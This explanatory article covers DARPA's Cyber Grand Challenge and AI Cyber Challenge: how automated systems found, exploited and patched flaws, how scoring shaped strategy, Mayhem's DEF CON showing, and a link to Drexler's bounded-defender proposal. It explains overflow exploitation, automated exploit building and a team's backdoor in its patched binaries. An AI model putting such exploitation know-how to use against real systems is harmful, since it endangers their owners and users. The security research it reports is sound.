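# The DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge and AI Cyber Challenge as Tests of Automated Defense

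## What were the two contests, and what did they ask machines to do?

The Cyber Grand Challenge and the AI Cyber Challenge were prize competitions in automated computer security. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the first from 2013 to 2016 and the second from 2023 to 2025. Both called for a program that finds security flaws in unfamiliar software, proves that they are real and repairs them, all without human help. DARPA calls such a program a cyber reasoning system, or CRS. In the 2016 final, seven machines competed live, attacking one another's copies of small programs written for the contest. In the 2025 final, the systems worked under time limits on real open-source code rather than attacking one another, and they could use large language models.

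DARPA wanted software flaws to be found and fixed faster. People still do most of this work by hand, and when DARPA (2016) announced the first winners, it cited analysts' estimates that a typical flaw lasts ten months before someone fixes it.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to crash it, control it or extract data from it. For example, a program might set aside 64 bytes of memory for a user's name and copy in whatever arrives without checking the length. A longer name overwrites the neighbouring memory. If that memory holds the address of the next instruction to run, the sender can change the address to control what the program does next. An input built to do this is an exploit. A patch is a change that removes the flaw and keeps the program working. In this case, one line that rejects long names would be enough.

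Other flaws leak data instead of giving attackers control. Heartbleed, a bug in widely used encryption software, let outsiders read private data from a server's memory. It went unnoticed for nearly two and a half years, until spring 2014. By then it had exposed an estimated half a million secure servers, according to DARPA.

The 2016 machines worked on binaries, while the 2025 systems had the source code. Source code is the text that programmers write in a language such as C or Java, with named variables and often comments. For C, a compiler translates this text into a binary, which consists of machine instructions, and most of the names and much of the structure are lost. Anyone who has only the binary must first work out what the programmer meant and then make the repair in machine instructions.

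### The tools

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to see which ones make it fail. Most modern fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reached, and build new inputs from the ones that reached new code. The method takes little computing power, but it is bad at hitting exact values. If a program reaches a flaw only when a 32-bit number *x* satisfies 3*x* + 7 = 1000, blind guessing will find the right *x* about once in four billion tries.

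Symbolic execution gets past it easily. It treats the input as an unknown, collects the conditions along one path through the program as equations, and passes them to a solver, which returns *x* = 331. But a program can have too many paths to explore. Forty independent yes-or-no branches give about a trillion paths, and real programs have far more branches.

Many memory errors also have no visible effect. A program that reads one byte past the end of an array, for example, usually keeps running. A sanitizer is a checking tool, compiled into the program, that makes it crash when such an error occurs. A large library has no single place to feed in test data, so someone writes a harness, a small entry program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to, say, the image decoder. Fuzzing through harnesses misses any flaw that no harness can reach.

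Large language models, which the 2016 teams did not have, are neural networks trained on large amounts of text, much of it code, to predict what comes next. Given a function, a model can suggest where a flaw may be, write a script that produces an input that might trigger it, or draft a patch. Its answers can sound right but be wrong, so a CRS that uses one still has to run the input and test the patch.

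### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA announced the first contest on October 22, 2013 (DARPA, *Cyber Grand Challenge Portal Info*). According to DARPA (2015), 104 teams registered and 28 reached the qualifying round, where their machines had 24 hours to work through 131 programs. That round took place on June 3, 2015 (LegitBS, *What is Cyber Grand Challenge*, 2016). Seven teams advanced, and DARPA gave each $750,000 to prepare. The programme's budget was $55 million, according to *Communications of the ACM*.

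The finalists were a mixed group:

- **Mayhem** came from ForAllSecure, a start-up founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers.
- **Xandra** came from TECHx, a joint team of the software company GrammaTech and the University of Virginia.
- **Mechanical Phish** was the work of Shellphish, graduate students at the University of California, Santa Barbara.
- **Rubeus** came from Deep Red, a team of Raytheon engineers.
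- **Galactica** came from CodeJitsu, a team affiliated with the University of California, Berkeley.
- **Jima** came from CSDS, which was one professor and one postdoctoral researcher at the University of Idaho.
- **Crspy** came from disekt, four regulars of the hacking-contest circuit who worked out of a technology incubator.

Mayhem won the $2 million first prize. Xandra took $1 million for second place and Mechanical Phish $750,000 for third.

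The final took place in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016, alongside the hacker convention DEF CON. DARPA's summary page, *CGC*, gives the final's length as nearly twelve hours, but the time stamps in Lunge Technology's archive of the event, *Cyber Grand Challenge*, span nine hours and twelve minutes and cover 96 rounds.

DARPA modeled the Cyber Grand Challenge on capture the flag, a game that human security experts play. Every team receives the same flawed programs and runs its own copies, which it patches while trying to break into everyone else's. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) kept this format but made any human help with analysis or patching during the event grounds for disqualification. The programs ran on an isolated network under DECREE, an operating system that DARPA had built for the contest, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. DECREE was deliberately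 simple. Programs on Linux can make hundreds of different requests of the operating system, while kevinkoo001's *Cyber Grand Challenge by DARPA* (2016) counts seven for DECREE.

Under the 2014 rules, machines would have connected directly to one another's hosts. LegitBS (2016), the group behind DEF CON's own tournament, describes a format in which teams did not launch attacks themselves but uploaded them to the scoring system, along with firewall rules and replacement binaries (patched versions of the programs). The referee credited working attacks and sound defenses and, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, also checked that a patched program still performed its original function. Every team could see every replacement binary, as LegitBS's *CGC Glossary* notes, so a rival could take a patch apart and look for flaws it had left unfixed.

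An attack had to take the form of a proof of vulnerability, or PoV. LegitBS's *Understanding Proofs of Vulnerability in CFE* sets out two types. For the first, the PoV declared which bits it could control in the instruction pointer (the register that holds the address of the next instruction) and in one other register, with at least 20 bits in each. The referee then specified values for those bits, and the PoV had to crash the target with exactly those values in place. A random crash would match 40 bits about once in a trillion tries. For the second type, the referee filled a region of the target's memory with secret random data, and the PoV had to leak part of it, which LegitBS's *Submitting a Challenge Binary* puts at four contiguous bytes.

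### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA worked with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health research, and with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI on the second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC). Forty-two teams entered, and a semifinal at DEF CON in August 2024 cut them to seven. After three unscored rehearsals, the scored round opened on June 26, 2025, and ran for about 143 hours. DARPA announced the winners on August 8. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of the contest. Its writers had access to the organizers' database and all seven finalists' code, and many of them are at Georgia Tech, one of the institutions behind the winning team.

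DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) lists the prizes:

- **Atlantis** won $4 million for Team Atlanta, which drew on Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and the South Korean universities KAIST and POSTECH.
- **Buttercup** won $3 million for Trail of Bits, a small New York security company.
- **RoboDuck** won $1.5 million for Theori, a group of AI researchers and security professionals in the United States and South Korea.

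The other finalists were FuzzingBrain, from the team all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain; Artiphishell, from Shellphish; BugBuster, from 42-b3yond-6ug; and Lacrosse, from a team of the same name. Shellphish was the only team name on both contests' lists of finalists.

The 53 challenges were based on real C and Java projects, including the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. The code bases ranged from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines. Most of the known flaws were synthetic vulnerabilities, which organizers wrote and planted themselves because published flaws might have appeared in a language model's training data. A system could also score with a zero-day, a real flaw unknown to the software's maintainers.

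DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) describes two kinds of task. In a full scan, the cyber reasoning system (CRS) searched a whole code base. In a delta scan, it received a code base and a proposed change, and looked for vulnerabilities the change had introduced or exposed. Each task came with harnesses and a deadline. The CRS submitted proofs of vulnerability (PoVs) and patches, which earned fewer points as the deadline approached. It could also judge bug reports of uncertain accuracy and match its own findings to one another. When the round opened, the organizers cut off each team's access to the cloud account its system was running in. They also threatened to disqualify anyone who tampered with the contest's infrastructure, and prohibited patches that merely hide a problem. In DARPA's example, a patch keeps a program from freeing the same piece of memory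 twice by never freeing memory at all.

In 2025, a PoV was a string of bytes that produced a reproducible crash when fed to a harness. The CRS did not have to show control of anything. A crash had also been enough in the 2015 qualifying round, but the 2016 final required more, so counts of "proven vulnerabilities" from the two finals are not directly comparable.

Unlike in the earlier final, no system in the 2025 final faced a rival's attack while it worked. The teams' work came into contact only afterwards, when the organizers tested each patch against every team's PoVs.

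| | 2016 final | 2025 final |
|---|---|---|
| Target code | Small compiled programs, written for the contest and for DECREE; no source code | Source code of real open-source projects in C and Java, most with planted flaws |
| Form of PoV | Control of two registers, or a leak of secret memory | Input to a harness that causes a reproducible crash |
| Did entrants attack one another? | Yes, through the referee | No |
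| Could rivals see patches? | Yes, every replacement binary | No; DARPA barred teams from sharing round data until it had announced the results |
| Tools allowed | Any automated analysis, including fuzzing and symbolic execution; no changes to the defended host's hardware or operating system | Any automated analysis; commercial language models from an approved list; a team's own models with prior approval; otherwise almost no internet access |
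| Time | 9 hours 12 minutes, in 96 rounds | About 143 hours, with a deadline for each task |
| Budget | $750,000 per finalist for preparation | $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credits per team for the final |

The figures in the budget row are not directly comparable, because the 2016 figure is money for building a machine and the 2025 figures are the most a finished system could spend during the final. DARPA allotted each 2025 team a further $100,000 of cloud computing for development.

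### Bounded defenders and AI safety

The contests bear on a proposal by Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, for how people might live alongside AI agents whose goals conflict with theirs. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposes that AI services could provide the defense. In a 2018 EA Global talk of the same title, he described a service as roughly a task that someone wants done in bounded time and with bounded resources, such as translation. He argues that superintelligent services could exist before superintelligent agents do, and that people could use them to prepare. Simulated attackers and defenders would first compete over designs. The defenders' side would then deploy the results with far more resources than any attacker could muster, and keep watch. Such services, Drexler writes, could "ensure physical security regardless of the preferences of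 unaligned or hostile actors". In his later restatement, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he expects that dangerous agents could emerge with relative ease. His sections on security services do not mention DARPA's contests, and the services he has in mind are far more capable than any CRS. But a CRS is a narrow automated defender with a fixed task, a time limit and a budget, and there have been few large public trials of anything like it. Neither final reproduced the advantage Drexler gives his defenders, who prepare unopposed and then outmatch any attacker. In 2016 the attackers were the other finalists, playing under the same rules, and in 2025 there were no attackers.

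## How did the 2016 machines attack and defend, and what decided the result?

The seven machines in the 2016 final played 96 rounds of a little under six minutes each. Mayhem won even though it stopped attacking about halfway through, and a machine that did nothing throughout would have come third. Both results follow from the scoring rules, under which teams lost points for deploying a patch but not for leaving a flaw that no rival could exploit.

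### One round, step by step

*Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018), the Shellphish team's paper on its own machine, reports that each team had 64 servers with a total of 1,280 processor cores. At the start of each round, each machine retrieved the list of programs in play from the referee. Each program was a small network service. According to *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), the rules allowed up to 30 programs at once and kept each one in play for at least ten rounds. Most rounds had 15 programs.

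DECREE, the contest's operating system, let programs exit, send and receive data, wait for data, allocate and release memory, and get random numbers, but not store files. The short list mattered because a symbolic execution tool needs a model of every request a program can make of the operating system. Many of Shellphish's members thought DECREE did more than anything else to make the contest possible.

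After analyzing a program, a machine could send the referee a proof of vulnerability (PoV), a replacement binary or a network filter (a set of rules for blocking suspicious traffic). The referee ran PoVs in the following round, and a machine could aim a different one at each rival. Replacement binaries and filters took effect a round later than PoVs, so if a machine submitted a patched program in round 10, the program was out of service in round 11 and back in round 12. During round 11, rivals could download the new version and look for flaws in it, but nobody could attack the program, and its owner could not use that program's flaw against anyone else.

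The referee also sent each program ordinary requests to check that it still worked. Each machine received a copy of most of this traffic, along with the exploits that rivals had sent it, and could detect when its own programs crashed. Machines still had difficulty detecting whether a rival had just exploited them. Crashes were an unreliable sign, and replaying the traffic often failed because the programs behaved differently each time.

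### How the referee scored a round

For each program in each round, a machine earned

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation.

Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and was the lower of two scores, one for function and one for performance. The function score depended on how many of the referee's test requests the program still handled correctly. The performance score depended on the largest of four figures: the growth in memory use, in processor time and in elapsed time, and a quarter of the growth in file size. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), the organizers' account of the scoring, says that the first 5% of overhead carried no penalty, so a file could grow by 20% without losing points. Availability was 0 in the round when a program was down for replacement. DARPA did not tell the teams in advance how it would convert extra overhead into lost points, because it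 did not want them to tune their machines to the formula.

Security was 2 if no rival's PoV worked against the program in that round, and 1 if at least one did. Six successful attackers therefore lowered a team's score no more than one did.

Evaluation rewarded attack. It was 1 + *n*/6, where *n* was the number of rivals that the machine exploited through that program.

The score for one program in one round could thus range from 0 to 400. A machine that left the original binary alone and attacked nobody earned 200 if no other machine broke the program and 100 if one did. The same inaction would have earned nothing in the qualifying round, where the organizers attacked every submission themselves and gave zero to any program that blocked none of their attacks. They dropped those attacks for the final because they expected few to still work once teams had begun to alter the binaries. A program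 then counted as secure if none of the other six machines broke it.

### When a patch paid for itself

Suppose a program stays in play for *T* rounds and the chance that someone exploits it in any round is *p*. Left unpatched, it earns 200 − 100*p* a round on average. Patching costs one whole round. After that the program earns 200*a* a round, where *a* is its availability with the patch, provided that the patch stops every attack. The two choices break even at

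*p* = 2 × [1 − *a*(*T* − 1)/*T*].

Over 20 rounds, an unpatched program with a chance *p* of being exploited in each round earns an expected 4,000 − 2,000*p* points. A patched program with 95% availability earns points in only 19 of those rounds, for a total of 19 × 190 = 3,610. Patching therefore raises the expected score only if the chance of being exploited is above 19.5% per round.

An availability of 95% is a harsher assumption than it looks, because a patch that slowed a program by 5% fell within the free allowance and cost nothing. With availability at 100%, the threshold drops to 10%. Programs that stayed in play for less time needed a higher risk to justify a patch:

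| Availability after the patch | Break-even risk per round, 10 rounds left | Break-even risk per round, 20 rounds left |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% |
| 95% | 29% | 19.5% |
| 85% | 47% | 38.5% |

The top row shows that a patch with no side effects was worth its downtime if the program would otherwise have been successfully attacked in more than two rounds.

A machine's own attacks do not change these thresholds, as long as they work equally well with and without the patch, because they multiply both scores by the same factor. But they do increase the number of points at stake. A machine that was safe itself and was exploiting all six rivals through a program gave up 400 points by taking that program down for a round.

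The actual risk can be worked out from the official data. The blogger fuzyll (2016) calculated in *the only winning move* that a perfect machine would have scored 568,800, or 400 points in each of 1,422 program-rounds (one program in play for one round). A machine that did nothing would have scored 258,500, compared with 284,400 if nobody had attacked. The difference of 25,900 means that at least one machine's exploit worked in 259 program-rounds, or 18% of them.

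That is close to the threshold in the worked example, but the risk varied widely between programs. *DARPA CGC Recap* (Auto, 2017) quotes a message from Chris Eagle, one of the organizers, who counted 82 programs in the final and proven vulnerabilities in only 20. Patching any of the other 62 meant downtime with no benefit. The 20 exploited programs were under successful attack for about 13 rounds each, and programs stayed in play for about 17 rounds on average, so for most of those 20 an early patch was well worth a round of downtime. The machines needed to distinguish the two groups before the attacks began.

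### How the machines found flaws and built exploits

All three prize-winners combined fuzzing with symbolic execution.

Mayhem had a symbolic executor and a fuzzer named Murphy. The two used a shared database to exchange inputs that reached new code, as ForAllSecure's David Brumley explained in a blog post quoted by Defense One (2016). Fuzzing made the final discovery for 67% of Mayhem's bugs and symbolic execution for 33%, according to Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*. He cautions that the split understates the contribution of symbolic execution, the slower method, because it often got past a difficult check first and the fuzzer then found the bug behind it.

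Mechanical Phish used a tool called Driller, which added symbolic execution to the open-source fuzzer American Fuzzy Lop, or AFL. It worked in a loop:

1. AFL altered inputs at random and kept any that took a new step through the program.
2. Driller followed each of those inputs through the code and noted the branches that no input had yet taken.
3. A solver computed an input that would take one of the missing branches.
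4. AFL received the new input and began altering it in turn.

Driller avoided most of the explosion in the number of paths because it followed only those that AFL had already found interesting. Shellphish also made the random numbers constant during fuzzing, since otherwise the same input might reach a piece of code on one run and miss it on the next.

A crash alone was not enough for a PoV, which had to show control of the program or leak secret data. In an example from Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, a function reserves 20 bytes for a name, and the fuzzer crashes the program by supplying a longer one. Mechanical Phish's exploit builder, Rex, replays the crash with the input treated as unknown and finds that bytes 21 to 24 become the address of the next instruction. To produce a working exploit, Rex uses the solver to find any input in which the first 20 bytes are attack code and the next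 four are the address of that code.

Rex had a fixed set of such techniques for a fixed set of crash types. It could not arrange the program's memory before triggering the flaw, as human attackers often do, so it relied on the fuzzer to happen to find a crash where the memory was already in a usable state. A separate tool, Colorguard, looked for leaks that caused no crash. Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but built exploits for only 15. Team Shellphish attributed part of the gap to a stray line of code that disabled the tool for services with several binaries, and part to scheduling faults that it never identified.

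Xandra paired AFL with a symbolic execution engine called Grace. Its developers focused particularly on recorded traffic, since the referee's test requests exercised parts of a program that random inputs would rarely reach. Each program had thousands of recordings, most of them repetitive, so a modified copy of AFL kept only those that reached new code. Some recordings also failed on replay. For example, if a service issued a random login code at the start of each session, the recorded code produced only an error message. According to GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge*, Xandra looked for strings that appeared in both the recorded question and the recorded answer, then swapped in candidates from the new session until the conversation got further than before. GrammaTech considered Xandra's attacks average overall but very quick when they worked.

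Most of the flaws that the machines proved were of the simplest kind. Eagle reported that most were stack overflows, like the overlong name, and that in his opinion only one PoV legitimately attacked the heap, the memory that a program reserves as it runs. In at least five of the 20 broken programs, the machines exploited a flaw that its authors had not intended.

### How they protected the programs

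A defender could repair a particular flaw or make the whole program harder to exploit. The second approach, called hardening, does not require knowing where the flaw is.

Mechanical Phish relied on hardening alone. Shellphish had planned to add repairs for specific flaws, but it was short of people and worried about taking the same program down repeatedly. Mechanical Phish's most important measure scrambled every return address, the stored address where execution continues after a function finishes. The program combined this address with a random number on entering a function and reversed the operation before using the address. An attacker who overwrote the address would send the program to an unpredictable place, usually crashing it without gaining the control that a PoV required. Other measures checked the targets of jumps and shifted the position of data in memory.

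In the contest, the secret data that attackers tried to leak always sat in the same region of memory, so Mechanical Phish added code that prevented a program from sending out any four consecutive bytes of it. This blocked a whole class of PoVs, but it would do little for a real server, whose passwords and keys are not confined to one known region.

Hardening slows a program down. Shellphish noticed that most of the contest's programs were compiled without the usual optimizations, so Mechanical Phish performed some of these itself and often recovered all the lost speed. It built up to three versions of each patch and submitted the one it expected to be fastest, which was also the most likely to be broken. It tested for broken programs only by feeding them a few fixed strings and checking that they did not crash.

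Xandra hardened programs and repaired them at the sites of confirmed crashes. In the talk *A League of Extraordinary Machines*, team member Davidson (2017) describes a check on returns and other indirect jumps. Xandra placed a one-byte marker at every legitimate destination, and the added code checked for it before a function returned. If the marker was missing, the program shut down. To save time, Xandra left out the check where it could prove mathematically that a jump was safe. It gave 10% of its computing power to defense and 80% to attack, yet Davidson reports that a rival got past its defenses in only one round, on one program.

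Mayhem also hardened programs and added checks where it had found bugs. According to Brumley, it started generating test cases as soon as a program arrived, then used them to compare each candidate patch's function and speed with the original's. Mayhem might hold back a patch that slowed the program by 5% unless there were signs of an attack.

Teams made little use of network filters. They could not measure the filters' effect on elapsed time beforehand, and Team Shellphish says all but two teams avoided them. Lunge Technology's *Scores as of this round*, a page from the official archive, lists new filters from Deep Red and TECHx. Price and colleagues describe the few filters as very simple, cutting off any session whose data seemed to refer to the secret region of memory. Attackers could also exploit the measurement of elapsed time. One team wrote PoVs that took control of a rival's program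 and then ran an endless loop, apparently to lower the victim's performance score.

### Copying a rival's work

DARPA published every replacement binary, so teams could steal each other's patches. LegitBS illustrated this with a hypothetical round in which a team finds that a rival's patch fixes the same flaw as its own but runs faster, and submits the rival's patch instead.

Shellphish put a back door into every program it patched, so that Mechanical Phish could exploit the binary at will if another team fielded it. Using the back door required answering a numerical puzzle within ten seconds. Shellphish had computed all 524,288 possible answers in advance, while a rival would not have had time to work one out.

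Teams could also steal exploits, because each victim received a recording of the attack. Price and colleagues saw this as the main risk of an attack-only strategy, since a victim could use the exploit against the attacker and cancel the advantage. Shellphish considered holding back its exploits for this reason, but it could not reliably tell whether rivals already had an exploit for the same program. It therefore chose to attack as early and as often as possible. Shellphish also designed Mechanical Phish to learn from incoming attacks, but a bug made it try to download the entire traffic record every minute, and it analyzed no traffic after the first 15 rounds.

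Teams seem to have studied rivals' patches less than DARPA had hoped. Shellphish ran only a quick analysis on them because it feared they might contain code planted to stall its tools, and it knew of no team that did more. However, Davidson's diagram of Xandra includes competitors' binaries among the inputs, so at least one other machine took them in.

### The final scores

The table lists the scores and Team Shellphish's counts of successful attacks, counting each success against one rival in one round once. The last column gives Davidson's estimate of what each team gained or lost by defending its programs.

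| System | Score | Successful attacks | Programs it exploited | Programs on which rivals exploited it | Net points from defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 187 | 11 | 16 | +8,372 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 214 | 4 | 14 | +1,630 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 402 | 15 | 12 | −12,146 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 265 | 6 | 15 | −10,429 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 392 | 9 | 16 | −17,197 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 22 | 2 | 18 | −10,659 |
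| Crspy | 236,248 | 210 | 6 | 17 | −24,690 |

Skill at attack does not explain the final ranking. Mechanical Phish had the most successful attacks and broke the most programs, and rivals broke fewer of its programs than of anyone else's. It still finished 15,590 points behind Mayhem, which ranked sixth of seven on both security and evaluation in Davidson's breakdown. Mayhem ranked first on availability and Xandra second. Jima barely attacked and had the worst record against exploits, yet it finished only about 1,100 points behind Galactica, which made nearly 18 times as many successful attacks.

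For five of the seven teams, defense lost more points than it gained. Davidson separates the totals for programs that someone exploited from those for programs that nobody exploited. Mechanical Phish gained 13,162 points on the exploited programs and lost 25,308 on the unexploited ones. Mayhem lost only 477 points on the unexploited programs, about what a team would lose from two or three rounds of downtime.

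Mayhem therefore chose its patches remarkably well. According to Team Shellphish, Mayhem patched just ten programs, and it exploited 11 over the whole final. These numbers are consistent with a strategy of mostly patching the programs it could break itself, on the assumption that rivals could probably break them too.

Xandra patched far more freely. Its scores suggest that it didn't wait for signs of an attack, although Team Shellphish guessed that it did. Xandra lost 13,441 points on the 62 programs that nobody exploited, equal to about 67 rounds of downtime, so it probably replaced most of them once. Its patches worked so well on the other 20 programs that it still came out slightly ahead.

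### What Shellphish lost by patching everything

Before the final, Shellphish considered never patching, patching a program only after launching its own exploit for it, and patching everything. It expected rivals to exploit about 70% of the programs, because machines had crashed that share in the qualifying round. Patching everything made sense at that rate, but the actual rate was 24%.

Mechanical Phish therefore submitted a patch in a program's second round, or one round later if it had an exploit to use first. If the referee's feedback was poor, it restored the original and never patched that program again. It produced patches for 78 of the 82 programs and withdrew 17 of them, ten because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it too much. A timing fault also made it submit different patches for the same program in successive rounds. It made 107 submissions in all, one fewer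 than Galactica, which made the most. Team Shellphish calls the policy "one of the worst strategies that we could have taken" and estimates that downtime alone lost it around 17,000 points.

Afterwards the team recalculated its score under the policies it had rejected:

| Policy | Mechanical Phish's score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch everything (actual) | 254,452 | 3rd |
| Do nothing at all | 255,678 | 3rd |
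| Attack but never patch | 267,065 | 2nd |
| Patch a program only after attacking it | 271,506 | 1st |

These results make the alternatives look slightly better than they should, because the calculation leaves the rivals' scores unchanged. A less protected Mechanical Phish would have given the rivals more successful attacks and more points. The margin over Mayhem in the last row is less than 1,500 points, so first place is uncertain. The broad finding is better supported, since Fuzyll used the raw data to reach a similar conclusion about doing nothing. His figure of 258,500 is higher because he counted a program as exploited only in rounds when an attack succeeded, while Shellphish assumed that attacks would continue once they had begun. Both figures could be somewhat too high if teams held back exploits that no longer worked on any patched rival. Team Shellphish doubts that this happened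 often, because Mayhem patched so few programs.

Some of the losses came from the referee's measurements. In round 39 Mechanical Phish patched one program, and in the next two rounds the measured performance of all its other patched programs fell sharply. It responded by withdrawing every patch, which caused more downtime. Over rounds 40 to 42 it scored about 4,900 points less than a machine that did nothing. Rubeus fell 6,300 points behind the same benchmark in rounds 26 to 29, and it missed third place by 2,693. TechBeacon (2016) attributed Rubeus's drop to a patch that had damaged performance. The referee's measurements may also have contributed, since Deep Red, the team behind Rubeus, told Shellphish that measurements of one program had affected its scores on others.

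Average availability differed between teams even in a program's first round, before anyone could have patched it, ranging from 98.2% for Mechanical Phish to 99.9% for Jima. Team Shellphish calculates that swapping the luckiest and unluckiest teams could have shifted scores by 3.2%, more than the gap between second and third place. The rankings below Mayhem are therefore weak evidence of which machine was better.

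### How Mayhem won after it broke down

Several accounts agree that Mayhem failed partway through the tournament. Zurier (2016), in *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*, reported that it crashed after the halfway point. Team Shellphish dated Mayhem's last successful attack to round 49. Fuzyll said it did nothing for the last 30 or so rounds because it was taking too long to receive data. TechBeacon suggested that Mayhem might have deliberately stayed inactive because it rated the risks of patching too high, but the evidence for a malfunction is much stronger.

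The round-by-round scores show that Mayhem lost few points because of the breakdown. At the end of round 49, it led Xandra by 9,544 points. In the remaining 46 rounds it scored 125,028, almost exactly the 125,300 that fuzyll's method gives a machine that does nothing. From round 71 to round 94, the two scores are identical. TechBeacon reported that Mayhem eventually recovered, but its score shows no gain from this.

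Only Xandra outscored the malfunctioning Mayhem over those 46 rounds, and it narrowed the gap by just 1,538 points. The other five machines were still working but scored less than Mayhem, even though rivals were now exploiting Mayhem more often. Of the 160 program-rounds in which Mayhem fell to an attack, 106 came after the first 49 rounds. Each of these halved Mayhem's score for one program for one round, but some rivals lost more points to downtime and faulty patches.

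Limited rehearsal probably contributed to the failures. DARPA gave the teams practice sessions against the real scoring system, but these came unannounced and usually lasted about 30 minutes, or five rounds, which was too short to reveal a fault that took hours to build up. Mechanical Phish could keep working with two-thirds of its servers down, according to Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, but errors of judgment and timing hurt it far more than broken hardware did.

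### Old bugs, patched in minutes

DARPA rebuilt several notorious flaws inside the contest's programs. One was the flaw exploited by SQL Slammer, a worm that infected 75,000 computers in under ten minutes in 2003. Zurier reported that six of the seven machines patched it and six produced a PoV for it. Six also patched the rebuilt Heartbleed, but only one produced a PoV. A third program contained Crackaddr, a flaw from the mail server sendmail, which TechBeacon says only Mechanical Phish found. Davidson says patching flaws of this kind took under five minutes.

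In DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), Mike Walker, who ran the contest, saw the final as a "clear proof of principle" for machine-speed defense. The machines did work at that speed, but the Heartbleed result also shows that a machine could block an attack without demonstrating the flaw behind it, as one would expect from hardening. This is useful to a defender in a hurry, though it is weaker evidence that the machines had identified and repaired the bug.

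### How far the case for restraint carries over

The penalty for patching was partly due to the contest's short time scale. A program that stays in play for 17 rounds loses 6% of its working life to one round of downtime, while a server that runs for a year loses about a thousandth of a percent to an interruption of the same length. Under the contest's scoring, the server's owner should accept a patch without side effects if the server would otherwise be under attack for more than two rounds, or about 12 minutes, in the year. The contest also scored an exploited program at half the value of a safe one, although a stolen customer database may harm its owner far more than a day offline.

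The attackers were also weak, failing to break 62 of the 82 programs even though all had flaws, so leaving programs unpatched looked safe. If they had been able to break 70% of the programs, as Shellphish had expected, patching everything could well have been right.

A patch that breaks or slows a program harms the server's owner for as long as the program stays in service. In tests on programs from the qualifying round, fewer than 2% of Shellphish's patches failed or ran too slowly, so the team chose not to test patches thoroughly during the final, where the rate was 22%.

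## How have automated systems done against human teams?

The day after it won DARPA's 2016 final, Mayhem entered the DEF CON capture-the-flag tournament against fourteen human teams and finished last. In 2025 and 2026, some AI agents (programs in which a large language model chooses and runs its own tools step by step) beat most of the human teams at security puzzles. When agents had to defend live services against human attackers, they finished in the middle of the rankings among student teams.

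### Mayhem at DEF CON

The 2016 DEF CON Capture the Flag tournament ran from August 5 to 7, according to Legitimate Business Syndicate's (LegitBS) *DEF CON Capture the Flag 2016* (2016). LegitBS, the organizer, redesigned it to accommodate Mayhem, which DARPA described as the first machine ever invited. The tournament adopted the format of the Cyber Grand Challenge, including DECREE, the round of downtime for each patch and the sharing of patches among rivals. The human teams had a friendlier interface to the scoring system than Mayhem did, but with the same functions.

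However, the captain of PPP, the Carnegie Mellon team that won, told Vamosi in *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?* that DEF CON used a dozen programs or fewer, all very hard, while most of DARPA's had been easy or of medium difficulty. The human teams also used some automation. PPP had written its own analysis tools for DECREE, including a small fuzzer.

Mayhem scored 72,047 points, compared with 73,368 for the team just above it and 113,555 for PPP, according to *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* by Legitimate Business Syndicate (LegitBS, 2016). These figures include a correction made after the event because the scoring system had failed to rerun exploits in later rounds. Mayhem finished last, but LegitBS says it pulled ahead of human teams many times, and Brumley says it was beating some of them on two of the three days. Alex Rebert, who captained the Mayhem team, recalled it being second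 or third from last during most of the serious play.

The small gap at the bottom of the table is weaker evidence than it looks. In DARPA's final, a machine that did nothing would have scored about 95% of the winner's total. If LegitBS's scoring penalized inaction as little, a weak team could have stayed within a few percent of a moderately good one.

### Skill or interface?

Mayhem's makers blame part of the result on the scoring system. DARPA did not share its own for fear of leaks, so LegitBS, the organizer, had to write another to the same specification and had little chance to test it with Mayhem.

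The worst fault was that the new system swapped the sender and the receiver in each team's copy of its network traffic. When PPP attacked Mayhem, Mayhem's copy showed Mayhem attacking PPP. This traffic is especially useful when the programs are hard, because it gives a first idea of what a program does. People noticed that the labels were reversed and read them accordingly, but Mayhem could not interpret them until Rebert spent much of a night fixing its software. It then found a few more crashes, a gain he considered significant.

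Nobody knows how many points Mayhem lost because of the fault. A member of PPP who had also worked on Mayhem told Vamosi that he still doesn't have a clear idea of how it would have done on equal terms. The swapped labels were the organizers' mistake and are not evidence of how well Mayhem finds flaws. But coping with such a mistake is a valuable skill in a defender, and one that the people had here and Mayhem lacked. Because of Rebert's repair, the final score was also not the work of a machine alone.

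The best evidence of Mayhem's skill is a single exploit. One program had a bug that let an attacker write a zero byte just outside the memory set aside for the data. PPP could crash the program this way but saw no practical route to what the rules required, control of the instruction pointer and a second register. George Hotz, who was known for unlocking the iPhone as a teenager, was still working on an exploit for PPP when Mayhem began using one against the team. It worked in stages:

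1. The zero replaced the lowest byte of an address stored on the stack, the memory where a program keeps the working data of its functions.
2. The program later used that address to restore its variables, and so restored the wrong ones.
3. With its variables scrambled, the program was open to a second attack that had not been possible before.

Brumley, apparently describing the same case, says Mayhem did the reasoning in a fraction of a second.

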